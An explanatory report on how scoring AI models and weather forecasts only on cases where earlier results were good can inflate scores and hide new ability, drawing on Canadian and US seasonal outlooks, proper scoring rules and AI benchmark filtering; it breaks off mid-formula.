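# Scoring AI Models and Forecasts Only Where Earlier Results Were Good, and the Ability This Can Miss

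## What it means to score only where past results were good

A common way to evaluate a forecasting system or an AI model is to score it only on the tasks, places or seasons in which it, or one of its predecessors, did well before. Weather services do something similar when they grey out regions on a map, and AI researchers do it when they discard test questions that existing models cannot answer. This saves money and removes noise, but it can also make a system look better than it is or hide abilities it has gained.

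In this report, the *task pool* is everything the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, such as all the questions or all the places and dates. A *subset rule* determines which part of the pool counts towards the score, and *coverage* is the share of the pool that the rule keeps. The *reference models* are the earlier AI models whose results the rule uses. The *target model* is the new one being evaluated.

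### Grey areas on a forecast map

Canada's weather service forecasts whether temperature and precipitation in the coming month or season will be above, near or below normal. It sets the boundaries so that each category occurs about a third of the time, which gives a guess a 33% chance of being right. A second map below each forecast shows how often the system's *hindcasts*, forecasts computed afterwards for past dates, had the right category. The hindcasts in Environment Canada's *Long-Range Forecast Users Guide* cover 1981 to 2010.

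Thirty years is a short enough record that luck alone could lift a useless forecast above the 33% expected from guessing. Environment Canada's *Long-Range Forecast Skill Maps* therefore sets the threshold near 40% and shows every place at or below it in grey. The agency advises readers not to use the forecast in those places. Here the pool is the whole map, the subset rule is "more than 40% correct in hindcasts", and coverage is the share of the map that isn't grey.

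Forecasters usually restate such percentages as a *skill score*, which measures how much better a forecast is than a simple baseline:

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A skill of 0 means no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 means perfect. If the baseline is guessing, 40% correct is a skill of 0.10 and 60% correct is a skill of 0.40.

Whether a greyed-out region counts toward a forecaster's average score depends on how the forecaster expresses ignorance about it. Mason, in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, explains that verifiers usually leave out places with no forecast but keep places where the forecaster stated the long-run odds. A forecaster who writes "one third, one third, one third" over a difficult region gets a poor score for it, while one who leaves it blank gets no score.

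A forecasting system with low average skill can also do well occasionally. Seasonal forecasts for Canada are generally weak, but during the strong El Niño of 1997–98 Environment Canada predicted above-normal temperatures for nearly the whole country and got 88% right. This is a single forecast from an extraordinary year, so it is weak evidence about the system as a whole. Still, a reader who dismissed forecasts for a region because of their low average skill over 30 years could have missed a useful one that year.

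### A test screened in advance by AI models

In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents (models that act through software tools) cope with flawed instructions, such as a missing value or a false premise. Before adding any flaws, they gave each candidate task with complete instructions to three "moderately capable" models and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. They did this so that later failures could not be blamed on impossible tasks.

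This is sensible for their own question, because their main measure is the proportional drop from clean to flawed instructions, and the score on a task that a model always fails cannot drop. With clean instructions, GPT-5.2, one of the models they then tested, got 91% on operating-system and database tasks but only 71.5% on tasks that involve calling outside services, even though at least two of the three screening models had solved each of those tasks. We can't tell from this design how many of the discarded tasks GPT-5.2 could have solved.

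The discarded part can be large. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of tool use, 24 models attempted 750 tasks. Of these tasks, 31% were solved by no model and only 2% were solved by all of them. A rule that keeps tasks solved by at least one model would therefore have a coverage of 69%, while a rule that keeps only tasks solved by every model would leave about 15 tasks.

### Two hundred tasks

In an invented example, an evaluator starts with 200 tasks, keeps the 120 that an old model solved, and drops the other 80. A new model solves 114 of the 120. It would also solve 40 of the 80 dropped tasks, but the evaluator doesn't test it on those.

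| | 120 kept tasks | 80 dropped tasks | All 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 120 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 120 (60%) |
| New model | 114 (95%) | 40 (50%) | 154 (77%) |

The new model looks slightly worse on the subset, where the score falls from 100% to 95%, but it scores 17 points higher than the old model on the whole pool.

The old model's 100% is not a finding. The subset rule guarantees it, and a successor can only tie with it or fall short. (Run the old model again and it would probably fall short too, since some of its 120 successes will have been lucky.)

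If *c* is the coverage, then:

pool score = *c* × (score on kept tasks) + (1 − *c*) × (score on dropped tasks)

The new model's score on the full pool is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. An evaluator who ran only the subset knows that the first term is 0.57, but knows only that the second is between 0 and 0.40. The true pool score could therefore be anything from 57% to 97%. Since the old model scored 60%, a new model that scores 95% on the subset could be anywhere from 3 points worse than the old one to 37 points better.

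### Performance and ability

That table shows only performance, which is how many tasks a system got right on a particular test. Ability is what the system brings to any test of that kind, and nobody observes it directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to separate the two. An evaluator can report the percentage of mazes in a test that a system solved, such as 80%, or the largest maze that it reliably solves. If the test used easier mazes, the percentage would go up, but the size of the largest maze should stay the same.

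Getting from performance to ability takes a theory of how the one produces the other. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI models nearly always have such a theory without stating it: they average the right answers, which treats every question as equally informative about ability. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, drops that assumption. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. In the two-parameter form that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted to the results of 102 language models, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task is

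P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the task's difficulty, and a model whose ability equals *b* has an even chance of success. The task's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

The same model gives the amount one task can tell an evaluator about θ, a quantity known as Fisher information:

I(θ) = *a*² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

This peaks at *a*²/4, when P is one half, and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. Seeing a model solve a task it was almost certain to solve, or fail one it had almost no chance of solving, barely changes the estimate of its ability. With *a* = 1, a task matched to the model's ability provides 0.25 units of information, while a task three units too easy or too hard provides about 0.045. It therefore takes five or six of the mismatched tasks to provide as much information as one matched task.

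How informative a task is depends on the model being tested, and this causes a problem for the subset rule. Suppose the old model has ability 0 and the new one has ability 2. The rule will probably keep an easy task of difficulty −1 and drop a hard one of difficulty 2. For the old model, the easy task is more informative, at 0.20 against 0.10. For the new model, the dropped task is more than five times as informative as the kept one, at 0.25 against 0.045.

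Hofmann and colleagues show the same shift on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. They simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training, and the most informative questions moved from the very easy ones at the start to the very hard ones at the end. This also happens with whole tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of curve to entire benchmarks and notes that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

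The formula reduces ability to a single number. Ho and colleagues accept this as a simplification and find cases where it fails. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, tended to beat their predicted scores on a coding test and fall below them on a test involving images. "Too hard" may therefore mean too hard for the reference models in particular. In the invented case, the new model may have lost the six tasks through bad luck, or it may be worse at that kind of task.

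### Why evaluators restrict anyway

They have decent reasons, and the first is cost. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, spent 23,000 hours of graphics-processor time on building and trying out a set of Finnish-language tests, 8,000 of them on evaluation alone. Much of what a full test run buys is also redundant. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the vast majority of questions on three safety-related tests carried little information about a model of median ability. Hofmann and colleagues, choosing questions to suit each model, got steadier and more valid results on the knowledge test MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions that random selection used. (Their method adapts to the target model. A subset frozen on the strength of old results does not.)

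The second reason is noise, because a model that guesses still gets a score, and that score varies by chance. The small models in *Signal and Noise* (2025), with a billion parameters or fewer, did no better than chance on multiple-choice tests, so ranking them on those tests would mostly reflect luck. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly one answer and mostly the other. It also removed CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, from its average because the test was too noisy, even though it considered the ability relevant and unlike anything else it measured.

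Kytöniemi and colleagues went further and used small models to choose the tasks for their test suite. They trained five models of 2.15 billion parameters each and kept the tasks on which scores rose fairly steadily with training, were clearly distinguishable from noise and random guessing, and ranked the models consistently. This excluded MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a set of arithmetic tasks, among others. They then ran the finished suite on much larger models, such as Gemma 3 27B and Llama Poro 2 70B. They limit their conclusion about the excluded tests to the small models and the set-up they used, and machine translation may have damaged some of those tests. But a 2-billion-parameter model's failure at arithmetic is weak evidence that arithmetic is a bad test for a 70-billion-parameter model. ScandiSent, a sentiment test that passed the screening, was too easy for the larger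 models, which all scored above 92%.

Some tasks that models fail are broken. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly automatic checks that reject correct solutions. This is a strong reason to distrust tasks that good models fail. But about 56 of the 138 showed no such flaw, and a rule that kept only the tasks o3 solved consistently would have discarded them too.

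The last reason is that some people use a system only where its past results were good. A farmer who consults the seasonal forecast only in the coloured areas wants to know how good it is there, and the average over all of Canada is no use to her. The same holds for a company that gives an AI model only the kinds of work it already does well. The restricted score is the right number for these users, provided that the past record holds up. Environment Canada warns that this is not guaranteed, and Mason notes that hindcasts tend to overstate the skill of a system whose builders tuned it on the same years.

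### An inflated score and a missed ability

Two things can go wrong. First, a reader may take the subset score as the score for the whole pool. In the invented case, the new model gets 95% on the subset but 77% on the whole pool. This is one form of *selection bias*, the error that arises when the chosen cases differ from the rest, or when the results used to choose them also count toward the score.

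The second is that new ability can go unseen because it appears in the part left out. The new model's 40 extra successes are more than a quarter of everything it can do in that pool. Such *hidden ability*, which a system has but the test does not measure, can be even larger in practice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If an evaluator had kept only the tasks passed at the start, about 170, the subset would have missed at least 417 of the later successes. Some of those are suspect, because OpenAI's combined automated and human review marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, but excluding all 200 would still leave more than 200 new successes. A success on a sound task can also mislead if the solution was in the model's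 training data. OpenAI gave this explanation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from the older test that its engineers had judged almost impossible.

Scoring only where past results were good can miss ability in forecasts too. Mason constructs a ten-year record in which a forecaster gives a wet season an 80% chance in five years, three of which are wet, and a 20% chance in the other five, two of which are wet. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), is 0.28. Saying 50% every year would have scored 0.25, and lower is better, so the skill score is −0.12. A rule that keeps only places with positive skill would drop this one, even though wet seasons were more common when the forecaster gave them a higher chance. The forecaster was overconfident, and replacing 80% and 20% with 60% and 40% raises the skill score to +0.04.

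Inflated scores and missed ability can occur separately. If the new model had solved none of the 80 dropped tasks, its 95% score would be inflated by 38 points, but no ability would be missed. If the evaluator reports the score as "95% of the tasks that the old model could do", the label corrects the inflation, but the 40 successes are still missing. To find them, the evaluator has to run the new model on the tasks that the old one failed, or at least on a sample of them.

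## Deciding which cases may be left out of the score

Whether an evaluator can safely leave a case out depends on how she picks it. If she is scoring storm warnings under an *outcome rule*, she counts only the days when a storm came. Under an *abstention rule*, she counts only the days when the forecaster was willing to make a forecast. Under a *record rule*, she counts only the places where storm forecasts did well in earlier years. All three rules reduce the share of cases scored, and the resulting scores may look similar. But only the outcome rule gives a forecaster a reason to misstate his beliefs about the scored cases.

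### Scoring only the days with storms

Suppose storms come on 10% of days. Forecaster A says 10% every day, and forecaster B says 100% every day. Forecaster C can partly tell the days apart: she says 40% on one day in five and 2.5% on the others, and storms do come at those rates. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | All days | Storm days only |
|---|---|---|
| A (always 10%) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
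| B (always 100%) | 0.90 | 0 |
| C (40% or 2.5%) | 0.07 | 0.48 |

A's score, for example, is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 over all days and 0.9² = 0.81 on storm days alone. B gets a perfect score on the storm days, even though it is useless and C is the best of the three.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe this as a trap for anyone who forecasts rare disasters. If people look at forecasts only after a catastrophe, it pays to predict catastrophe all the time. They list newspaper stories that celebrated the few economists who had called the 2008 financial crisis. They also recount how an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people without a warning. (A higher court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

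The trouble is easiest to see in the algebra. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a storm is *p* and states *q*. The Brier score she expects is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so she does best with *q* = *p*, which makes the Brier score proper. If the evaluator leaves out the days without storms, only *p*(1 − *q*)² remains, and that is smallest at *q* = 1 whatever she believes.

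Milder versions of the outcome rule distort forecasts too. If storm days count *w* times as much as other days, her best statement is

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If the chance of a storm is 10% and storm days count nine times as much as other days, a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 50%. Lerch and colleagues give the general result, which they take from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011). If the true probability density of an outcome *y* is *g*(*y*) and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*), the best density to report is proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*), so a forecaster who knows the weights can calculate exactly how far to move the reported forecast from an honest one.

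A weight that depends only on what people knew before the day began, such as the place or the month, does not cause this problem. It multiplies both terms of the expected score by the same number, so *q* = *p* is still best. That number can be zero, so the evaluator can drop whole regions or months without giving anyone a reason to lie about the others.

### How a perfect forecaster loses

In practice, a forecaster who exaggerates may know quite a lot, even though B looks foolish in the storm example. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise. The predictable part accounted for a third of the variance, and the outcomes averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to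 it.

Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, the unconditional forecaster 0.99 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, their errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist scored best.

The perfect forecaster loses there because an extreme outcome usually needs luck as well as a strong predictable part, and nobody can forecast the luck. When the outcome in this simulation is 2, the perfect forecaster's forecast is 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster wins even on the extreme cases when the predictable part is strong enough relative to the noise, so the dilemma is worst in fields like seismology and macroeconomics, where prediction is hard.

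### Giving weight to extremes without selecting them

An evaluator may have good reasons to care more about storms than about drizzle. The usual remedy starts from the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of *z* or less, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the actual outcome *y* was *z* or less, and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *z*, the squared difference is a Brier score for the question "will it stay at or below *z*?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. The threshold-weighted version simply counts some thresholds more than others:

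twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

The weight depends on the threshold *z*, which the evaluator picks in advance, and not on the outcome *y*. To focus on heat above 40 °C, the evaluator sets *w*(*z*) to 1 above 40 and to 0 below. Every day still counts toward the average. If a forecaster put most of her probability above 40 °C and the day reached only 38 °C, the false alarm worsens her score.

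Lerch and colleagues applied these scores to their simulated forecasters, with the threshold at 1.64, which cuts off the top 5% of outcomes:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The weighted score again ranks the extremist last, but it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the one who knew only the long-run odds. A smoother weight, which rises gradually around the threshold, separates them better, with scores of 0.053 and 0.062.

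The same paper compares four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, the best was a flexible model that predicts each series from its own past and lets its coefficients and volatility drift over time. For inflation one quarter ahead, its CRPS was 0.143, against 0.167 for a plainer model with fixed coefficients. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation, the plainer model scored better, with 0.214 against 0.236. They write that the plainer model then looks best for both growth and inflation. Their inflation figures mostly favour another model, which predicts four economic series together, but either way the flexible model is no longer the best.

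Under the restricted scores, all four models oddly seemed to forecast inflation worse for the current quarter than for a quarter much further ahead. For the flexible model, the CRPS was 0.236 at the shorter range and 0.179 at the longer one. Chance may have contributed, since the sample was only about ten quarters, but it is hard to believe that the models really forecast next year more accurately than the present. With threshold weights, the flexible model again had the best inflation score, at 0.018 against 0.026 for the plain model one quarter ahead.

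Lerch and colleagues found that weighting the tail didn't reliably help a statistical test pick the better of two forecasters from a limited number of cases. Part of the reason is that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for choosing between two fully specified distributions compares how probable each one made all the data, including ordinary cases. Also, when no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above it, and the forecaster who placed less wins. In one of their simulations, this favoured a forecaster who underestimated the risk of extremes.

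*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) answers these doubts, which had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. It argues that a weighted rule is useful when the evaluator cares about only part of the range. The rule can identify a forecast that is good there but poor elsewhere, which would do badly on an ordinary score. The case for using weights therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and weights won't make up for having too few storms.

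There is also a proper way to score forecasts on the storm days alone, but it tests only how well they predict a storm's strength. Allen, Bhend and colleagues describe such a score in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*. It first converts each forecast into a conditional one, which predicts how strong the wind will be if it exceeds the threshold. The evaluator then scores that conditional forecast on the days when the wind did exceed it. Forecasters can't gain by exaggerating the chance of a storm, because the conversion removes that chance from the forecast. For the same reason, a forecaster who gave the storm a 1% chance and one who gave it a 99% chance will tie if they agree about its strength. To cover this gap, Allen and colleagues discuss adding a Brier score for whether the wind exceeds the threshold.

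All of these remedies need forecasts expressed as probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious fix for forecasts that give a single number, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes one.

### Record heat and AI weather models

An outcome rule can make a good system look bad, and this may have happened to AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, especially when a record was broken by a large margin. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that such models are structurally limited in forecasting weather more extreme than their training data.

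Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that these three models each produce a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which makes a model predict the average of the possible futures. Such a forecast will fall short on days that turn out to be extreme, just as the perfect forecaster did in the simulation. The perfect forecaster's average shortfall was two thirds of the outcome, or 1.33 for an outcome of 2 and 2 for an outcome of 3. Even an ideal forecast of the average would therefore produce a shortfall that grows with the size of the record.

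They then tested newer AI models that produce an *ensemble*, a set of many forecasts used to estimate probabilities, against the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. To score forecasts over land in 2022, they used the 1979–2021 record for each place and calendar month as the threshold. For heat two days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted score 20.8% better than the physics-based ensemble, but its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse on the cases where a record was broken.

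The gap widened for the most extreme heat, at least two local standard deviations beyond the old record. WeatherNext 2 was 60.9% better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting such heat over all cases, but 17.9% worse on the 28 cases in which it occurred. The ensemble had forecast it about eight times as often as it happened, so it had some of forecaster B's advantage on those 28 cases.

With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell, so the improvement doesn't mean that it is better at forecasting records when they come. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but someone planning for a heatwave may care more about how well a model forecasts the records that do fall. The results are better for the other three AI models, which all had smaller threshold-weighted errors where records did fall as well.

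The results also depend on which weather data are used. Van Velthoven and colleagues took both the old records and the 2022 outcomes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the AI models were trained. They warn that this may penalise the physics-based ensemble, whose climate differs from ERA5's. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also fixed their thresholds from past climate but took the outcomes from the European Centre's operational analyses. Even with these data, the physics-based ensemble predicted record heat too rarely, and WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better three days ahead. This time the AI models also had smaller errors on the record cases alone. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the result depended on the time of day. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations,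 WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead.

The two papers make it hard to argue that AI models in general cannot forecast record heat, but they cover only one year, and the results for wind are less clear. When Van Velthoven and colleagues tested the older kind of AI model, which gives a single forecast, the AI models had larger errors than the physics-based forecast on actual wind records, whichever data they used.

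### When the forecaster declines to choose

The US Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, issues seasonal outlooks in three categories, much like Canada's. Where its forecasters see no clear signal, they label the area "equal chances" and leave it white on the map. They choose these areas before the season, so the outcome can't affect the choice, but this means the forecasters decide which places count toward the score.

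The Center grades its outlooks with the *Heidke skill score*. If *T* is the number of places and *H* is the number where the favoured category came true, then

Heidke score = 100 × (*H* − *T*/3) / (*T* − *T*/3)

This is an ordinary skill score times 100, with guessing (*T*/3 hits) as the baseline. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives −50 as the worst possible score. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, an article on the US government's climate website, describes two ways of handling the white areas. The *restricted score* leaves them out, while the *all-area score* counts each white place as a third of a hit.

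The two are tied together by simple arithmetic, which a technical note from the Climate Prediction Center sets out. Let *T*₁ be the number of places with a favoured category and *H*₁ the number of hits among them, so that the coverage is *c* = *T*₁/*T*. The restricted score is

*S*₁ = 100 × (*H*₁ − *T*₁/3) / (2*T*₁/3)

Now assume that a third of the white places count as right. Total hits are then

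*H* = *H*₁ + (*T* − *T*₁)/3

Subtract *T*/3 from both sides, and the white places cancel: *H* − *T*/3 = *H*₁ − *T*₁/3. The all-area score is therefore

*S*₂ = 100 × (*H*₁ − *T*₁/3) / (2*T*/3) = *S*₁ × *T*₁/*T* = *S*₁ × *c*

So the all-area score is the restricted score times the coverage. This is the same as giving one point for each hit, subtracting half a point for each miss, giving nothing for each white place, and dividing by the total number of places.

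This all depends on the assumption about the white areas. Under the Center's scoring, that assumption is a convention that no weather could contradict, because "equal chances" scores exactly zero skill whether the season was unpredictable or the forecaster missed an obvious signal. The convention also caps the all-area score. The Center's note describes choosing a forecast's cut-off so that coverage is about 60%, and at that coverage even a flawless set of calls would score only about 60.

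The two figures can be far apart. According to *Grading the 2019-2020 Winter Outlook* (2020), that winter's temperature outlook for the contiguous United States scored 47 over the whole area and more than 70 where forecasters had favoured a category. If the formula holds, they had favoured one over at most 47/70, or about 67%, of the area. The precipitation outlook scored 20 and 34, which implies that they had favoured a category over about 59% of the area.

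Those coverages are inferred from the formula, so they can't be used to test it. For the forecasts below, the Climate Prediction Center also published the coverage, in its *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Monthly Verifications* and *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification*.

| Forecast | Restricted score | Coverage | Restricted score × coverage | Published all-area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous US temperature, June 2026 | 25.43 | 75.43% | 19.18 | 19.18 |
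| Alaska temperature, April–June 2026 | −23.56 | 47.11% | −11.10 | −11.1 |
| Alaska precipitation, April–June 2026 | 80.89 | 35.44% | 28.67 | 28.67 |

The formula also works for bad forecasts. In Alaska, the temperature forecasters did worse than guessing where they made a call. They made no call for the white half of the map, which halved how far their all-area score fell below the score for guessing.

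### What each score encourages

In an invented example, a forecaster makes calls for 200 of 300 places and gets 120 right, a hit rate of 60%. Her restricted score is 40 and her all-area score is 26.7. She could also make calls for 50 of the remaining places, where she expects to be right half the time. Those calls would contain real information, since she would be right only a third of the time by guessing. If she makes them and gets 25 right, her restricted score falls to 37, while her all-area score rises to 30.8.

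Adding a new call raises the all-area score whenever the call has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, but raises the restricted score only if the call is better than the forecaster's current average. *Seasonal Verification Part 2* likewise says that the restricted score encourages caution and the all-area score encourages risk. Under the restricted score, a forecaster could, at the extreme, colour in one small region she is nearly sure of and leave the rest of the country white.

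For its official performance reports, the Climate Prediction Center uses a 48-month running average of the Heidke score for the favoured category. NOAA's *U.S. Temperature Forecasts Skill 2.0 (Updated Observational Dataset)* specifies that this measure covers only regions where forecasters made a prediction. A forecaster who cared only about the official figure would have a reason to leave out her weaker predictions, but that incentive is not evidence that anyone at the Center does this. Since 1995 the score has averaged about 12 across all regions and 22 where forecasters made a prediction, so they have hardly confined themselves to a few safe regions.

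Robert Livezey, who worked for the National Weather Service, wanted to replace the Heidke score. In *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, Livezey (2004) complained that forecasters can manipulate the Center's version in several ways, and that its rewards and penalties ignore both the difficulty of a forecast and the size of an error. A forecast of "above normal" earns the same score whether the season turns out near normal or unusually cold. He recommended the Gerrity score, a related measure for ordered categories that he considered practically free of these faults.

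The score also counts only the favoured category, not the stated probability, so a forecaster who says 40% gets the same credit as one who says 90%. The one-in-three baseline becomes too easy to beat as the climate warms, because more than a third of seasons are then "above normal". The 2019–20 outlook was based mainly on long-term trends, and that winter was the sixth warmest on record in the contiguous states. Some of the 47 points may therefore reflect the trend more than any insight into that particular winter.

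According to Livezey, the Center and others defended the Heidke score by saying that it had a long history and that customers were used to it. He replied that the professionals could easily learn a new score and that the customers generally didn't understand the old one.

Changing the formula would not settle how to treat the white areas, and it seems best to publish both the restricted score and the all-area score. An all-area score of 20 could mean a restricted score of 20 with a call everywhere, or a restricted score of 80 with calls on a quarter of the map. Someone who lives in a coloured area wants the restricted score, while someone deciding whether seasonal forecasts are worth what the country spends on them wants the all-area score. The Center already publishes both on its verification pages, along with the coverage, and this takes almost no extra work.

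### Language models that decline questions

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that sometimes answers "I don't know". Suppose model P declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right, while model Q answers all 100 and gets 70 right. P scores 90% on the questions it answered, compared with Q's 70%, but P's score falls to 54% if declined questions count as wrong.

An evaluator can settle this by deciding how many points to deduct for a wrong answer. If each one loses *k* points, P scores 54 − 6*k* and Q scores 70 − 30*k*, so P scores higher when *k* is above two thirds. The penalty also determines when a model should guess. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* points on average, which is better than declining only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of half a point, the model should guess when *p* is above one third, as in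 the all-area Heidke score. With a penalty of three points, it should be at least 75% sure before guessing.

None of these scores measures how well P could have done on the 40 questions it declined. It would have matched Q's 70 by getting 16 of them right. To find out, the evaluator has to make P answer them and score those answers separately, so that they don't count against a model that was right to be unsure.

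### Leaving places out because of their past record

*Seasonal Verification Part 2* maps the average skill of US temperature outlooks from 1995 to 2014. Skill was highest in the desert Southwest and poor in the central plains. An evaluator could use this map to announce that she will score next winter's outlook only in the Southwest. Canada's grey areas are based on the same kind of rule, as are AI benchmarks that keep only the tasks earlier models could solve.

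If she uses the Brier score, it is still proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than their true beliefs. This is because she set the weights, 1 in the Southwest and 0 on the plains, before the winter started. Van Velthoven and colleagues rely on the same argument when they take their thresholds from historical records without looking at the new outcomes.

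But forecasts for the plains now add nothing to the score, whether they are honest, lazy or absurd. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if forecasters can get the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities. The full Brier score is strictly proper for the whole map, whereas the restricted one is strictly proper only for the Southwest. It discourages forecasters from misstating their beliefs about that region, but it can't stop a reader from taking the Southwest result as a result for the whole country.

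The threshold-weighted CRPS has the same problem, since two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get identical scores. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore also report the ordinary CRPS, which changes how some models compare. For wind two days ahead, the AI models ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast beat the physics-based ensemble on records, but over the full range of wind speeds their errors were 19.5% and 18.6% larger than the ensemble's.

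Leaving out cases can also hide a model's ability. Wessel and colleagues compared AI models with a physics-based ensemble on record heat in different regions. In Australia and the southern extratropics, WeatherGen was only 1–2% better than the ensemble, while WeatherNext 2 was 9–12% better. An evaluator who used WeatherGen as her reference model and dropped the regions where it had no real advantage would have missed WeatherNext 2's useful advantage there, even though her scores for the remaining regions would have been proper.

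A record rule can also select times, such as El Niño winters, as long as the forecaster knows the condition when she makes the forecast. An evaluator can't wait for the results and then decide that some cases were unsuitable. The Climate Prediction Center's technical note warns against pointing to isolated successes after the fact, particularly when overall skill is zero or below. The equivalent in AI testing is dropping tasks that the target model has just failed. That is an outcome rule even if the evaluator calls it quality control. A record rule starts to become an outcome rule whenever the results used to select the cases also count toward the score.

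## Choosing the subset on one set of results and scoring it on another

An evaluator who keeps the cases with the best past scores will keep some that did well through luck. The luck doesn't carry over to the next test, so the kept cases do worse the second time, even if the system hasn't changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The same luck inflates any score the evaluator computes from the results she used to choose the cases.

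### A hundred coin flips

Suppose a model has a true success rate of exactly 50% on each of 100 task types. An evaluator who doesn't know this tries it ten times on each type and keeps the types with seven or more successes. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten successes and failures. Of these, 120 contain seven successes, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The chance that she keeps a given type is therefore

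(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.172

and she keeps about 17 of the 100. Their average number of successes is

(7 × 120 + 8 × 45 + 9 × 10 + 10 × 1) / 176 = 7.39

or 74% of the ten attempts. On fresh attempts, the same 17 types average 50%. The 83 types she dropped averaged 45% the first time, and they average 50% on fresh attempts too.

Suppose she then tests a new model, exactly as good as the old one, on the 17 kept types. It scores about 50% and looks 24 points worse than the old one. The new model's score is accurate for those types, because its results played no part in choosing them. The old model's 74% is misleading, so she has to run that model on them again to compare the two fairly.

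Canada's weather service greys out unreliable regions on its maps, which carries the same risk. If the cut-off is exactly 40% and the years are independent, a place where the forecasts are no better than guessing still has a 17% chance that at least 13 of its 30 hindcasts are correct, which would keep it in colour. Places that stay in colour this way would show 47% correct on average, although their true rate is 33%. Because neighbouring places share the same weather, these places will tend to form patches that look like regions of real skill.

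### How much of a high score is luck

Real task types differ in difficulty, so a high score usually reflects both luck and ability. If the true success rates average *m*, the best estimate of the true rate behind an observed one is roughly

expected true rate = *m* + *r* × (observed rate − *m*), where *r* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

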